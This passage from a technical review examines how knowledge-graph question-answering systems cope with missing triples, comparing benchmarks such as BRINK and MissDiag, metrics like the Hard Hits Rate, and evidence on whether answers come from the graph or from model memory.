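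However, the scores probably understate what the models know. Two experts given only the names could reasonably choose different constraints for the same relation, and Bakker and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the task. They also counted an axiom as wrong if the ontology entails it but does not list it. If the ontology states that every pizza is a food and every food is a thing, a model gets no credit for proposing "every pizza is a thing", even though this follows.

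## What happens when the fact asked for is missing from the graph?

Knowledge graphs often lack the triple that would answer a question. This kind of gap is simpler and much more common than an axiom missing from an ontology. Freebase, for example, has no birthplace for most of the people in it.

Other triples in the graph may still entail the answer, or at least make it likely. Systems that combine a language model with a graph usually do much worse when they have to infer the answer than when they can look it up. Performance drops less for systems trained on the graph than for those that rely on prompting. But the tests give no credit for answering "unknown", even when the remaining facts don't determine the answer.

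### Why most benchmarks hide the gaps

*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) attributes the gaps in real graphs to their size, their constant change, and the many relations that occur in only a few triples. Some classes of entity also have far more of their facts in the graph than others.

People who use a graph run into missing facts, but most benchmark questions don't involve them. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* that WebQuestionsSP, Complex WebQuestions and GrailQA include only questions for which a correct query returned an answer from the graph. The facts needed to answer every question are therefore in the graph, so a system can do well by finding them without inferring anything.

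A system's benchmark score can be much higher than the share of all questions it answers correctly if the benchmark includes only questions whose necessary triples are in the graph. Suppose people ask 100 questions and the graph lacks a necessary triple for 40 of them. A system that cannot infer missing triples and answers 80% of the other 60 correctly would score 80% on such a benchmark, but it would answer only 48 of the 100 questions correctly.

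### Deleting triples from a complete graph

Researchers can create gaps by deleting triples and asking the same questions again. In their earlier study of incomplete graphs, Zhou and colleagues did this with three systems from the section on search: Reasoning on Graphs, which first plans a sequence of relations; Think-on-Graph, which explores hop by hop; and G-Retriever, which selects a subgraph by similarity. They deleted up to 20% of all triples at random. In a separate test, they found a shortest path from each question's entity to an answer and deleted one triple on it.

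The table gives accuracy on WebQuestionsSP in percent, meaning the average share of a question's right answers that appeared in the output.

| System | Complete graph | 20% of all triples deleted | One triple on a path deleted | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| G-Retriever | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |

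A damaged graph was still better than none. Random deletion caused a small loss because it rarely removes the triples a question needs. If a question needs one triple, deleting a fifth of the graph removes that triple in a fifth of cases. If Reasoning on Graphs had fallen back to its accuracy without a graph in exactly those cases, it would have lost 0.2 × 26.3, or about 5 points. It lost 4.6, as one would expect from a system that seldom finds the answer another way. This calculation is rough because some questions need more than one triple.

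In some cases the graph still held another route to the answer. After Justin Bieber's nationality was deleted, the graph still linked him to London, Ontario, and London to Canada. Asked which country he was born in, Reasoning on Graphs answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". Both went in the right direction but stopped too early. The systems also failed on the time zone of Nigeria, although the graph still gave the time zone of Bauchi, one of its states. Inferring a country's time zone from one of its regions works for Nigeria, which has a single time zone, but could give a wrong answer for Russia, which has several.

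Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, in this kind of test, a deleted fact may not follow from the remaining ones. If it doesn't, reasoning can't recover it, so a lower score doesn't show that the system reasons badly.

### BRINK: deleting only what a rule can restore

The same group then built a benchmark to avoid this flaw. BRINK, short for Benchmark for Reasoning under Incomplete Knowledge, deletes a triple only if a rule can derive it from triples that stay in the graph. Zhou and colleagues made it in four steps:

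1. A program called AMIE3 searches the complete graph for rules, such as "if x has the spouse y, then y has the spouse x".
2. For each rule, another program picks up to 30 cases in which the premises and the conclusion are all in the graph, and deletes the conclusion. The premises have to stay, including those that other selected cases need.
3. GPT-4 turns each deleted triple into a question. It gives one entity, chosen at random, and asks for the other.
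4. The answer key lists every right answer in the complete graph. The one whose triple is missing is the "hard" answer.

They also removed some questions where the same answer came up too often, since a model could otherwise do well by guessing a common answer.

AMIE3 rates each rule by three main numbers. Its support is the number of pairs of entities for which the premises and the conclusion are all in the graph. The other two are fractions:

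head coverage = support / number of triples with the conclusion's relation

confidence = support / number of pairs for which the premises hold

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GR-Agent*, build a smaller benchmark in the same way and illustrate it with this rule:

parent(x, y) ∧ sibling(y, z) → uncle(x, z)

Suppose a graph has 200 pairs (x, z) in which z is a sibling of x's parent. For 90 of these pairs, it also has the triple uncle(x, z), so the rule's support is 90. If the graph contains 120 uncle triples in total, the rule's head coverage is 90/120, or 0.75. Its confidence is 90/200, or 0.45.

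The other 110 pairs are a mixture of aunts, for whom the conclusion is false, and uncles whose triple is missing. The missing uncles shouldn't count against the rule, so AMIE3 also computes a more generous confidence. It counts a pair against the rule only if the graph lists at least one uncle for x, assuming it then lists them all. If the graph lists an uncle for x in 150 of the 200 pairs, the generous confidence is 90/150, or 0.6.

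BRINK uses rules with a confidence of at least 0.3, a generous confidence of at least 0.4 and a head coverage of at least 0.1. The uncle rule, which does not account for aunts, meets all three thresholds.

The benchmark covers three graphs. Family contains the relatives in a set of synthetic families, while FB15k-237 and Wikidata5m are parts of Freebase and Wikidata.

| Graph | Triples | Deleted triples | Rules | Test questions |
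|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 17,615 | 1,830 | 145 | 198 |
| FB15k-237 | 204,087 | 5,904 | 1,066 | 540 |
| Wikidata5m | 20,510,107 | 32,101 | 235 | 3,465 |

The limit of 30 cases per rule can't have applied to Wikidata5m, because 235 rules with 30 cases each would give at most 7,050 deletions. In the main tests, random numbers replace entity names so that a model cannot answer from memory.

### The Hard Hits Rate

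A system can get credit on BRINK without any inference. If a man has four brothers and the graph lacks the triple for only one, naming any of the other three counts as a hit under a measure that asks for one right answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the Hard Hits Rate:

Hard Hits Rate = questions where the system names the hard answer / questions where it names any right answer

If a system names some right answer to 60 of 100 questions and the hard answer to 45 of those 60, its rate is 45/60, or 75%. The rate can be below 100% even on the complete graph, since a system may name one brother and leave out the others. The important measure is how far the rate falls when the triples are removed.

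The measure ignores questions that a system gets entirely wrong, so a system that answered only ten questions and found the hard answer each time would score 100%. It also doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a system could raise its rate by listing every relative it finds. BRINK also reports F1, which penalises both kinds of error.

### How the systems did

Zhou and colleagues tested six systems. Reasoning on Graphs, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever were trained on BRINK's training questions for each graph. Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph and StructGPT used GPT-3.5 with no training. StructGPT lets a model fetch parts of a graph through a fixed set of functions. The Hard Hits Rate of every system fell significantly on every graph, even on Family, where the rules are about relatives and should be easy to recognise.

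Results for one trained and one untrained system suggest how large the losses are, although the paper does not name the graph they come from. The scoring accepts partial matches, but Zhou and colleagues report that stricter scoring shows the same pattern.

| System | Hits, complete graph | Hits, incomplete graph | F1, complete graph | F1, incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs (trained) | 69.5 | 63.0 | 44.0 | 33.2 |
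| Plan-on-Graph (untrained) | 57.6 | 45.3 | 30.2 | 18.6 |

Reasoning on Graphs lost about a quarter of its F1 and Plan-on-Graph more than a third. The contrast is sharper in the scores El Khatib and Difallah reproduce for Wikidata5m with the real names. StructGPT had the highest F1 on the complete graph, 81, but fell to 40 on the incomplete one. Plan-on-Graph fell from 71 to 34. The two best trained systems started at 78 and 79 and fell only to 62 and 68. G-Retriever scores about equally low on complete and incomplete graphs because it retrieves by similarity and finds much the same entities whether or not a triple links them.

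Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs helps systems learn to use indirect routes. The trained systems also had the advantage that their training questions came from the same mined rules as the test questions, so they could learn which patterns hold in a particular graph. GPT-3.5 had to infer from the question alone that, for example, the currency of a city's economic output can reveal the currency of a film's budget.

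For symmetric relations, however, Plan-on-Graph found the hard answer more often than Reasoning on Graphs did when the direct triple was missing. Zhou and colleagues think training may have tied Reasoning on Graphs too closely to the patterns it had seen. The comparison probably rests on few questions, since only 27 of the 1,066 rules for FB15k-237 are symmetric. In the *GR-Agent* experiments, which used the newer GPT-4o mini, Plan-on-Graph's Hard Hits Rate on symmetric relations was 50.0%.

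One of BRINK's examples also casts doubt on how much inference these questions need. For the question "Who is Ian Holm's spouse?", the benchmark deletes spouse(Penelope Wilton, Ian Holm) but keeps spouse(Ian Holm, Penelope Wilton). The remaining triple already answers the question as GPT-4 worded it, although the paper says a system has to infer the answer by reversing that triple. Only a question about Penelope Wilton's spouse would require the symmetry rule. Because BRINK randomly picks which entity the question names, about half of the questions from symmetric rules should be simple look-ups.

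The system in this example had retrieved the right triple but still answered "Marriage". It had also retrieved irrelevant paths, which led through actors who had shared award nominations with Holm to the types of union those actors had entered into. The system failed to pick out the right triple among these paths, which is different from failing to apply symmetry.

In about 70% of the failures, the system had not retrieved any path that supports the correct answer, and in the other 30% it had one and still answered wrongly. In one retrieval failure, the question was about the source of the number of mortgages in New York City. The graph listed the US Department of Housing and Urban Development as the source for Manhattan. It also contained the fact that Manhattan is in New York City. The retriever found neither fact and returned a path to Pace University, which the system gave as its answer.

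### Rules that often fail

BRINK is meant to guarantee that each question remains answerable, and it does so in a limited sense. The rule and its premises are still available, and the original graph contained the conclusion. But a rule with a confidence of 0.3 may lead to a conclusion that the graph doesn't contain in seven out of ten cases. Some of those conclusions are true and others are false, so the premises of such a rule make the answer more likely but do not entail it.

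In the paper's example from the Family graph, person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is an uncle of person 14. The benchmark's expected answer is that 205 is a brother of 139, but that is wrong if the uncle is the mother's brother. The two premises don't establish which side of the family the uncle is on, so a careful reasoner would look for his parents before answering.

The examples from the other two graphs are also guesses:

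- *Annie Hall* is an American film, the United States contains New York, and the GDP of New York is in dollars, so the film's budget is in dollars. The same rule would put the budget of a British film in pounds, although many such films have budgets in dollars.
- The Nokia Lumia 620 followed the Lumia 610 and belongs to the series "Nokia Rise", so the 610 belongs to it too. This rule fails whenever a phone is the first of a new series.

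*GR-Agent* opens with an even weaker example, inferring that Brad Bieber is Justin's uncle because Brad's son Jaxon is Justin's brother. Those facts would normally make Brad Justin's father.

The answer key is still correct because it comes from the complete graph, but a low score is ambiguous. A system that doesn't identify person 205 as a brother is right given the evidence it has, yet it scores the same as one that failed to find the evidence. A system that treats the uncle rule as certain gets credit for the hard answer, because BRINK selects only cases in which the rule gives a true conclusion. If it also lists the mother's brothers, its F1 falls, but its Hard Hits Rate does not.

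To check that the questions are answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave models the supporting path and the rule. GPT-4o named the right entity for 91% of the questions on Family, 94% on FB15k-237 and 90% on Wikidata5m, and GPT-3.5 did so for 84–88%. This shows that a model can apply a rule it is given, but not that it should accept the rule as true. A system under test also has to find the rule without help.

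The low threshold was a compromise, chosen after testing values from 0.1 to 0.6. Lower values let in unreliable rules, while higher ones concentrated the questions on too few relations. Even so, a separate score for rules without exceptions, such as the symmetry of marriage, would show how much of the loss comes from failed reasoning and how much from caution. It might also change the comparison between trained and untrained systems, because training partly teaches a system which unreliable rules lead to answers marked correct.

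### Which missing triples hurt most

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, compare different kinds of gap. They used 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, a benchmark that supplies a small graph of relevant triples, the support graph, with each question. They kept the question and the answer key fixed and deleted 30% of the support graph in one of four ways:

- **At random.**
- **Near the question's entity.** This removes triples that touch the entity in the question but do not touch an answer.
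- **By relation.** This removes all the triples of the most frequent relation, then those of the next, until the quota is full.
- **Near the answer.** This removes triples that touch an answer, then triples one hop further away.

Here are the results for 9 of the 13 systems. The second column is F1 with the complete support graph, and the columns after it show the points lost. A negative number is a gain.

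| System | Complete | Random | Near the question's entity | By relation | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev (trained) | 80.8 | 4.5 | −1.2 | 2.7 | 11.9 |
| NuTrea (trained) | 77.2 | 1.9 | −9.9 | −2.7 | 12.2 |
| NSM (trained) | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |
| StructGPT | 52.9 | 9.6 | −0.7 | 8.0 | 13.8 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 79.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
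| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, triples in the prompt | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, triples in the prompt | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 |

Deleting triples near the answer lowered performance the most for all 13 systems, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Wang and colleagues also raised the share of deleted triples from 10% to 50% for two of the prompted models. The drop from deletions near the answer grew, while the drop from deletions near the question's entity hardly changed.

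Deleting triples near the question's entity helped some systems, including NSM, which gained 24.1 points. Wang and colleagues explain that the deleted triples may distract a system from the relevant ones. Another likely reason is that the procedure uses the answer key to spare every triple that touches an answer, so the triples left around the question's entity are more likely to lead to one. If an entity has five links and only one leads to the answer, deleting three of the others raises the chance that a random choice is right from one in five to one in two. When editors forget to enter facts in a real graph, they don't spare the useful ones in this way.

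The more elaborate systems in the table did worse than a plain prompt. StructGPT and the three systems below it all ran on the same Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Putting the triples in that model's prompt gave an F1 of 85.3, compared with 79.5–81.7 for the three agents that explore a graph step by step and 52.9 for StructGPT. The agents are designed to search graphs that don't fit into a prompt, but these support graphs do fit, so each search step only added a chance of discarding something useful.

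The ranking of methods partly reverses when triples near the answer are missing, with plain prompting scoring 64.0, below Think-on-Graph at 68.1 and Plan-on-Graph at 68.3. The agents may have filled some gaps from memory, as Think-on-Graph is designed to do when its search fails, but this can't be confirmed from the experiment.

*MissDiag* has a flaw that BRINK avoids, which is that deleting a triple can leave a question with no answer in the remaining graph. A drop in F1 is then the correct outcome for a system that sticks to the graph. The results fit this explanation. Across the four models that had the triples in the prompt, deletion near the answer lowered F1 by an average of 26.7 points on the smallest support graphs and 7.4 on the largest, which have more alternative routes. The drop was also about twice as large on questions with several answers (30.2 points) as on questions with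 one (14.4). Wang and colleagues do not separate the questions that remained answerable from the rest, so the drops of 10 to 21 points mix unavoidable losses with failures of reasoning.

### Looking for a detour

If the rest of the graph supports the answer, a more thorough search may find it. The GR-Agent system gives a language model a tool that lists every sequence of relations leading away from an entity, up to a number of hops the model chooses. For Justin Bieber and a limit of two hops, the list includes "parent", "sibling", "parent, son" and "parent, spouse". A second tool fills in the entities along these sequences, and the model selects the paths relevant to the question. If none are relevant, it can raise the limit.

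This closely matches how BRINK makes its questions, since the premises of a mined rule usually form such a path. In that paper's test, GR-Agent with GPT-4o mini beat the other untrained systems on both graphs, Family and FB15k-237, and the trained ones on FB15k-237. Its Hard Hits Rate on FB15k-237 was 63.6% for symmetric rules and 43.5% for hierarchy rules. It did worse than Reasoning on Graphs on rules that compose several relations, which are the most common of the named types.

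Asked which country the French department of Calvados is in, the system found the right answer by a roundabout detour. It went from Calvados to its capital, Caen, back to Calvados, and then to France, which contains it. The step through Caen adds nothing, but the rule AMIE3 had mined included it.

### Letting the model supply the missing triple

*Generate-on-Graph* (2024) uses the language model as a second source of facts. The model alternates between thinking, searching the graph and generating new triples. If the graph doesn't list a brother for Justin Bieber, for example, the model can write the triple (Justin Bieber, brother, Jaxon Bieber) itself and continue the search. If the model's recall is wrong, a false triple enters the chain of evidence. Even a true triple may have no source that a reader could check, which is the subject of *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026).

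This method worked better than Think-on-Graph on questions about well-known people and places. With GPT-4, and with 40% of the triples that the questions depend on deleted, it scored 80.3% on WebQuestionsSP, compared with 71.8% for Think-on-Graph. In *MissDiag*, however, its score fell 19.8 points when triples near the answer were missing, a far larger drop than the other two agents had, and it scored lower than both.

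BRINK is a much harder test for this method because, without names, the model cannot answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues first had to adapt the method, since it relies on prompts and other shortcuts written for two Freebase question sets. The table gives the method's results in percent. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all questions for which the method gave the hard answer.

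| Graph | Some right answer | Hard Hits Rate | Hard answer, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 60 | 96 | 58 |
| Family, incomplete | 58 | 28 | 16 |
| FB15k-237, complete | 46 | 57 | 26 |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 20 | 23 | 5 |

On Family, the numbers in the first column barely changed, but the Hard Hits Rate shows that the system had mostly stopped finding the missing relative and was naming others whose triples remained. These results show that the method makes up for missing facts by recalling them and hardly infers them from the rest of the graph. It may still be useful on graphs with real names.

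### Predicting the missing triple from the graph

*Explore-over-Graph* replaces the model's recall with link prediction, the task of judging which missing triples are likely. It uses ComplEx, a statistical model related to DistMult. ComplEx also gives every entity and relation a list of numbers, but these are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It scores a triple by

score(h, r, t) = Re( Σ hᵢ · rᵢ · t̄ᵢ )

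where Re takes the real part and the bar over t reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Because only the tail gets this treatment, swapping head and tail can change the score. With lists of a single number, let Ann be 1, Ben be *i* and "older than" be *i*, where *i* × *i* = −1. Then "Ann is older than Ben" scores 1 · *i* · (−*i*) = 1, and "Ben is older than Ann" scores *i* · *i* · 1 = −1. DistMult has to give both the same score.

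Take the question of who is married to the Prince of Wales, in a graph that has lost the triple for Prince William's spouse. The system proceeds as follows:

1. A language model splits the question into two: who holds the title, and who that person's spouse is.
2. The search reaches William. The system lists the relations attached to him in the graph and adds those that are common for entities of his type. If people take part in 1,000 triples and 80 of them use "spouse", that relation gets a weight of 0.08. "Spouse" can therefore be a candidate although William has no such triple.
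3. The language model picks the relevant relations, working through the candidates in groups of about 30.
4. ComplEx ranks the entities in the graph as possible tails of (William, spouse, ?). A small language model filters the best of them, and the large one chooses from what is left.
5. The large model decides whether it can answer. If it can't, the search continues from the new entities.

El Khatib and Difallah tested this on incomplete versions of WebQuestionsSP and Complex WebQuestions. They deleted 40% of the triples on the paths from questions to answers, along with any other link between the same two entities, and trained ComplEx on the remaining triples. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each system named a correct answer.

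| System | WebQuestionsSP, complete | WebQuestionsSP, 40% deleted | Complex WebQuestions, complete | Complex WebQuestions, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no graph | 76.0 | 76.0 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| Generate-on-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 78.7 | 66.6 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 82.0 | 69.7 | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| Explore-over-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
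| GPT-5.5, no graph | 79.1 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-5.5 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| Explore-over-Graph, GPT-5.5 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 75.9 |

Explore-over-Graph lost the least on WebQuestionsSP and had the highest score on both incomplete graphs with either model. El Khatib and Difallah conclude that a stronger language model alone does not solve the problem of missing facts, and Think-on-Graph's losses with GPT-5.5 support this.

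But the gains look smaller when compared with the models' results without a graph. With 40% of the crucial triples gone, Think-on-Graph with GPT-5.5 did no better than the model alone, and Explore-over-Graph beat the model alone by 4.7 points on one set and 1.9 on the other. With GPT-3.5, Explore-over-Graph led the model alone by 1.6 points on both sets, and the other three systems did worse than the model alone. The GPT-3.5 results come from separate studies, so small differences between them mean little. El Khatib and Difallah write that models answering without a graph score well below their system. That is true on complete graphs, but the difference is often small on incomplete ones.

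Without link prediction, the system's score on the incomplete WebQuestionsSP fell from 77.6 to 62.0. Removing the extra relations that are typical of an entity's type lowered the score only to 73.8. Puzzlingly, the version without link prediction scored higher with 80% of the crucial triples deleted (67.0) than with 40%. El Khatib and Difallah suggest that the score depends on which triples are deleted and which other paths survive, as well as how many triples are missing.

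Ranking entities is the weak point. In a controlled test, the language model usually chose the right entity if it was among the candidates, so its accuracy closely tracked the quality of the candidate list. Missing facts hardly affected the choice of relations. The model picked a right first relation about 80% of the time whether the graph was complete or had lost 80% of its crucial triples. Searching also takes fewer tokens when the system can fill a gap instead of looking for a way around it. On the incomplete WebQuestionsSP, the system used about 5,600 tokens per question, a third fewer than Plan-on-Graph.

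On the incomplete graph in BRINK's version of Wikidata5m, Explore-over-Graph reached an F1 of 52. The previous best for an untrained system was 40, but 52 is still well below the 62 and 68 of the two best trained systems. The names were visible in that test, so the language model could also recognise the right answer from memory when choosing among the candidates.

A predicted triple is a guess, however high its score. ComplEx always ranks some entity first, even when the query is for the spouse of a person who never married. The language model that chooses among the candidates is the only safeguard against a false triple.

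## Do the answers come from the graph or from the model's memory?

A system can answer correctly without using the graph, because the model may have learned the fact in training. In the last section's tests, GPT-5.5 with no graph did about as well as Think-on-Graph running on GPT-5.5 with a damaged graph. Accuracy alone doesn't show which answers came from the graph.

Experiments that hide the entities' names, use newer facts or trace individual answers all suggest that a substantial share of the answers comes from the model's memory. Their estimates of that share differ, and some of what looks like memory has another explanation.

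### Reachable, correct and supported

*Beyond Reachability* (Ling, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "Which diseases are associated with proteins targeted by imatinib?" Imatinib is a cancer drug, and one right answer is chronic myeloid leukemia. In a biomedical knowledge graph, one path leads from imatinib to its target protein, ABL1, and then to the leukemia. Another path reaches the leukemia through a contraindication, a condition in which doctors should avoid a drug. This second path doesn't support the answer because it contains no target protein.

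An evaluation therefore has to ask three questions about each answer:

- Was a right answer in the evidence that the system retrieved? If it wasn't, a correct answer came from memory or a guess.
- Was the system's answer correct?
- Does the path that the system cites support the answer?

Ling and colleagues measured all three on BioHopR, a set of one- and two-hop biomedical questions, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They compared a plain search with one that favours the relations in the question. They also compared a general-purpose ranking model with their own, which takes account of relations. The table gives percentages.

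| Search and ranking | Right answer retrieved | Top answer right | Top answer right and path valid | Right answers with an unsupporting path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, general | 86.1 | 64.1 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Guided, general | 91.2 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 35.3 |
| Plain, relation-aware | 87.3 | 70.8 | 50.6 | 28.5 |
| Guided, relation-aware | 94.8 | 77.2 | 60.2 | 22.0 |

Even the best system cited a path that didn't support the answer in more than a fifth of the cases it got right. Two annotators judged each path without seeing which system had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed on 88% of the paths, so noisy labelling is unlikely to explain the result.

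The exact share of right answers with an unsupporting path is less certain. In a second experiment, which fixed the retrieved paths in advance, nearly the same system was right about as often (76.6%), and 68.1% of its answers were both right and supported. This means 11% of its right answers had a path that did not support them, half the figure in the table. Ling and colleagues do not explain the difference.

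They also gave the ranking models pairs of paths that led to the same right answer, one valid and one not. The general model ranked the valid path higher 49% of the time, which is about chance, and the relation-aware model did so 81% of the time. A ranking model can therefore be good at recognising right answers without being able to tell whether a path supports them.

The usual way of weighing evidence contributes to this because attention weights over the retrieved paths always add up to one, so a single path gets the full weight however bad it is. When Ling and colleagues gave their system candidates with only invalid paths, it accepted 41% of these candidates. Adding a term for the absolute strength of the evidence reduced this to 17%.

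Their system can return only entities it has retrieved, so the model's memory can't add an answer from outside the evidence, but it can still influence the choice among the candidates. Llama's first answer was right 22% of the time without any graph. A valid path doesn't prove that the model used it, since the model could recognise a familiar answer and then cite a path that fits. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change what the model can remember or what the evidence contains.

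### Numbers, identifiers and names

BRINK, the benchmark that deletes triples a rule can restore, normally replaces entity names with random numbers. Zhou and colleagues also ran their six systems with official identifiers and with names, so Barack Obama could appear as 39, as the Freebase identifier "/m/02mjmr", or as "Barack Obama". On the graphs drawn from Freebase and Wikidata, F1 was consistently higher with names, whether or not the graph was complete. With official identifiers, it was nearly the same as with random numbers.

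Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems rely heavily on memorised facts. On this reading, the name "Barack Obama" prompts the model to recall what it learned about him, while his identifier doesn't, even if the model saw it in training.

But names would also help a reader with no memory of these entities. One BRINK question asks for the currency of *Annie Hall*'s budget. If the evidence lists entities 2896, 9397 and 1109, the model has to work out from the relations which one is a currency. If it lists the United States, New York and the United States dollar, the choice is obvious even to someone who has never heard of the film. A shared surname also suggests a family relationship. A system that retrieves by similarity, like G-Retriever, has little to match when an entity's label is a number.

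The official identifiers reveal no more about an entity's type than random numbers do, so they can't distinguish the two explanations, which both predict no benefit from them. The gain on the complete graph can't distinguish them either, because readable names make the right triple easier to find, but a model could also fall back on memory when its search fails.

Adding a fourth condition, in which each entity has an invented name of the same kind, would separate the two readings. Obama would become another plausible person and the dollar another plausible currency. The total gain from real names then splits into two parts:

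real − number = (real − invented) + (invented − number)

Each term is the F1 score with that kind of label. The first bracket is how much memory adds to F1, and the second is how much readable labels add. If invented names did as well as real ones, memory would explain none of the gain.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) used such invented names, though not on BRINK. It took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and produced two matching sets of documents, one with real names and one with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale, so that names derived from other names still matched. The questions for both sets need the same steps. Models did better with real names, and retrieving documents narrowed the gap but did not close it, so memory helped even when the evidence was available.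 In *ImplicitHop*, models also followed long chains in the prompt much better with real names than with invented ones.

Other results show that the effect depends on the task. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 200 triples about past and present countries and asked, for example, how many relations of a certain type a country had. Replacing the real names with invented ones changed the overall results by only 0.2%. Memory could hardly have helped, because the prompt held only part of the graph. If it listed only some of France's borders, knowing how many neighbours France has would not give the right count. The result still suggests that models read plausible invented names as easily as real ones, which the four-way test would require.

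*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that hiding the entities lowered performance a lot on some general benchmarks and only a little on others. The size of the drop was not significantly related to the number of entities or the length of the input.

Memory probably explains part of the gain on BRINK, but how much is unknown. The systems ran on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and newer models remember more facts.

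### Questions newer than the model

To keep a model from answering from memory, a test can hide names or ask about things that happened after the model's training data ends. Older question sets can't use the second method because their answers have been on the web for years. Gu and colleagues mention MuSiQue, a 2021 set whose questions were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama 3.3 70B now reaches an F1 of more than 26 on it without that text.

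Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs*, show how such contamination can build up. They had three Qwen models answer questions about films and sport without retrieval, using a question set made in March 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training data ends | Films | Sport | Films, fast-changing facts | Sport, fast-changing facts |
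|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | June 2023 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | October 2023 | 34.3 | 23.8 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | mid-2024 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 22.3 | 27.4 |

When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021) and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). A retrieval system would therefore score higher with Qwen3 than with Qwen2 even if its retrieval had not improved.

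Lin and colleagues argue that better general ability can't explain the increase, because Qwen3's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was only 6.7% higher than Qwen2's. That comparison is weak because the ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little, and the 84-point gap implies that voters would prefer Qwen3 about 62% of the time. Four more months of training data also seem too little to explain the 10-point gain on films between the two older models. The fast-changing facts and the Villeneuve example are better evidence.

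### What retrieval adds on recent papers

To reduce the overlap with training data, Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench, which generates new questions from recent research papers:

1. A program collects papers on a chosen subject from the preprint site arXiv, posted after the models' training data ends.
2. A language model extracts entities and relations from them to build a knowledge graph, and the program links each relation to the passages that support it.
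3. The program samples a path through the graph, and a language model turns the path and its passages into a question with an answer.
4. A language model discards questions that the evidence can't answer or that refer to "this paper".

The first edition has 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, public policy and bioinformatics. People who checked a sample judged 92% of the answers correct. The process can be repeated on newer papers for newer models.

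The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2, in percent, on the 863 questions about artificial intelligence. The last column is derived from Lin and colleagues' results for each question type. Counterfactual questions ask how a conclusion would change if, for example, a study had used another dataset.

| System | All questions | Counterfactual questions | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
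| Model alone | 37.8 | 78.3 | 31.6 |
| Passages | 43.7 | 16.4 | 47.8 |
| Triples one hop away | 27.6 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Passages and triples one hop away | 49.4 | 9.2 | 55.5 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 34.8 | 42.5 | 33.6 |
| Think-on-Graph | 40.7 | 22.6 | 43.4 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 38.7 | 13.7 | 42.5 |
| EvoReasoner | 75.7 | 88.2 | 73.8 |

Across all questions, the three best-known graph systems score within about three points of the model alone. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph scored 17.5% and 16.6%, below the model alone at 23.1%. This casts doubt on the large gains these systems reported on WebQuestionsSP and Complex WebQuestions. Lin and colleagues suspect that models learned much of the discontinued Freebase in training, so results on those sets may overstate how well the systems work on an unfamiliar graph.

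However, the overall scores understate how well the graph systems do. On the questions that aren't counterfactual, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph beat the model alone by about 11 or 12 points, and Reasoning on Graphs by two. They lose most of this advantage on the counterfactual questions, which a model can often answer acceptably from general knowledge. When Lin and colleagues read the answers of the system that had only triples from one hop away, they found that it often replied "I don't know". Similarly, passages add six points overall but 16 on the questions that aren't counterfactual.

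The comparison with older benchmarks is also confounded. A program extracted this graph from text, and in a separate test that program captured only 71% of the facts that people had listed, so a system that searches only the graph starts with gaps. Reasoning on Graphs ran on general models here, presumably without the fine-tuning that teaches it a graph's relation names. The best system, EvoReasoner, reads both passages and triples, and the group that developed it also developed the benchmark and the extraction program. Its lead shows that the questions can be answered from the evidence, but another group should repeat the comparison.

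Choosing recent papers did not fully prevent answers from memory either. DeepSeek answered almost a third of the non-counterfactual questions without any evidence, although the papers were newer than its training data. New papers repeat many old facts, such as which family a well-known algorithm belongs to, and a model can sometimes guess the rest from the field's earlier work in its training data.

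### Triples that the model supplies itself

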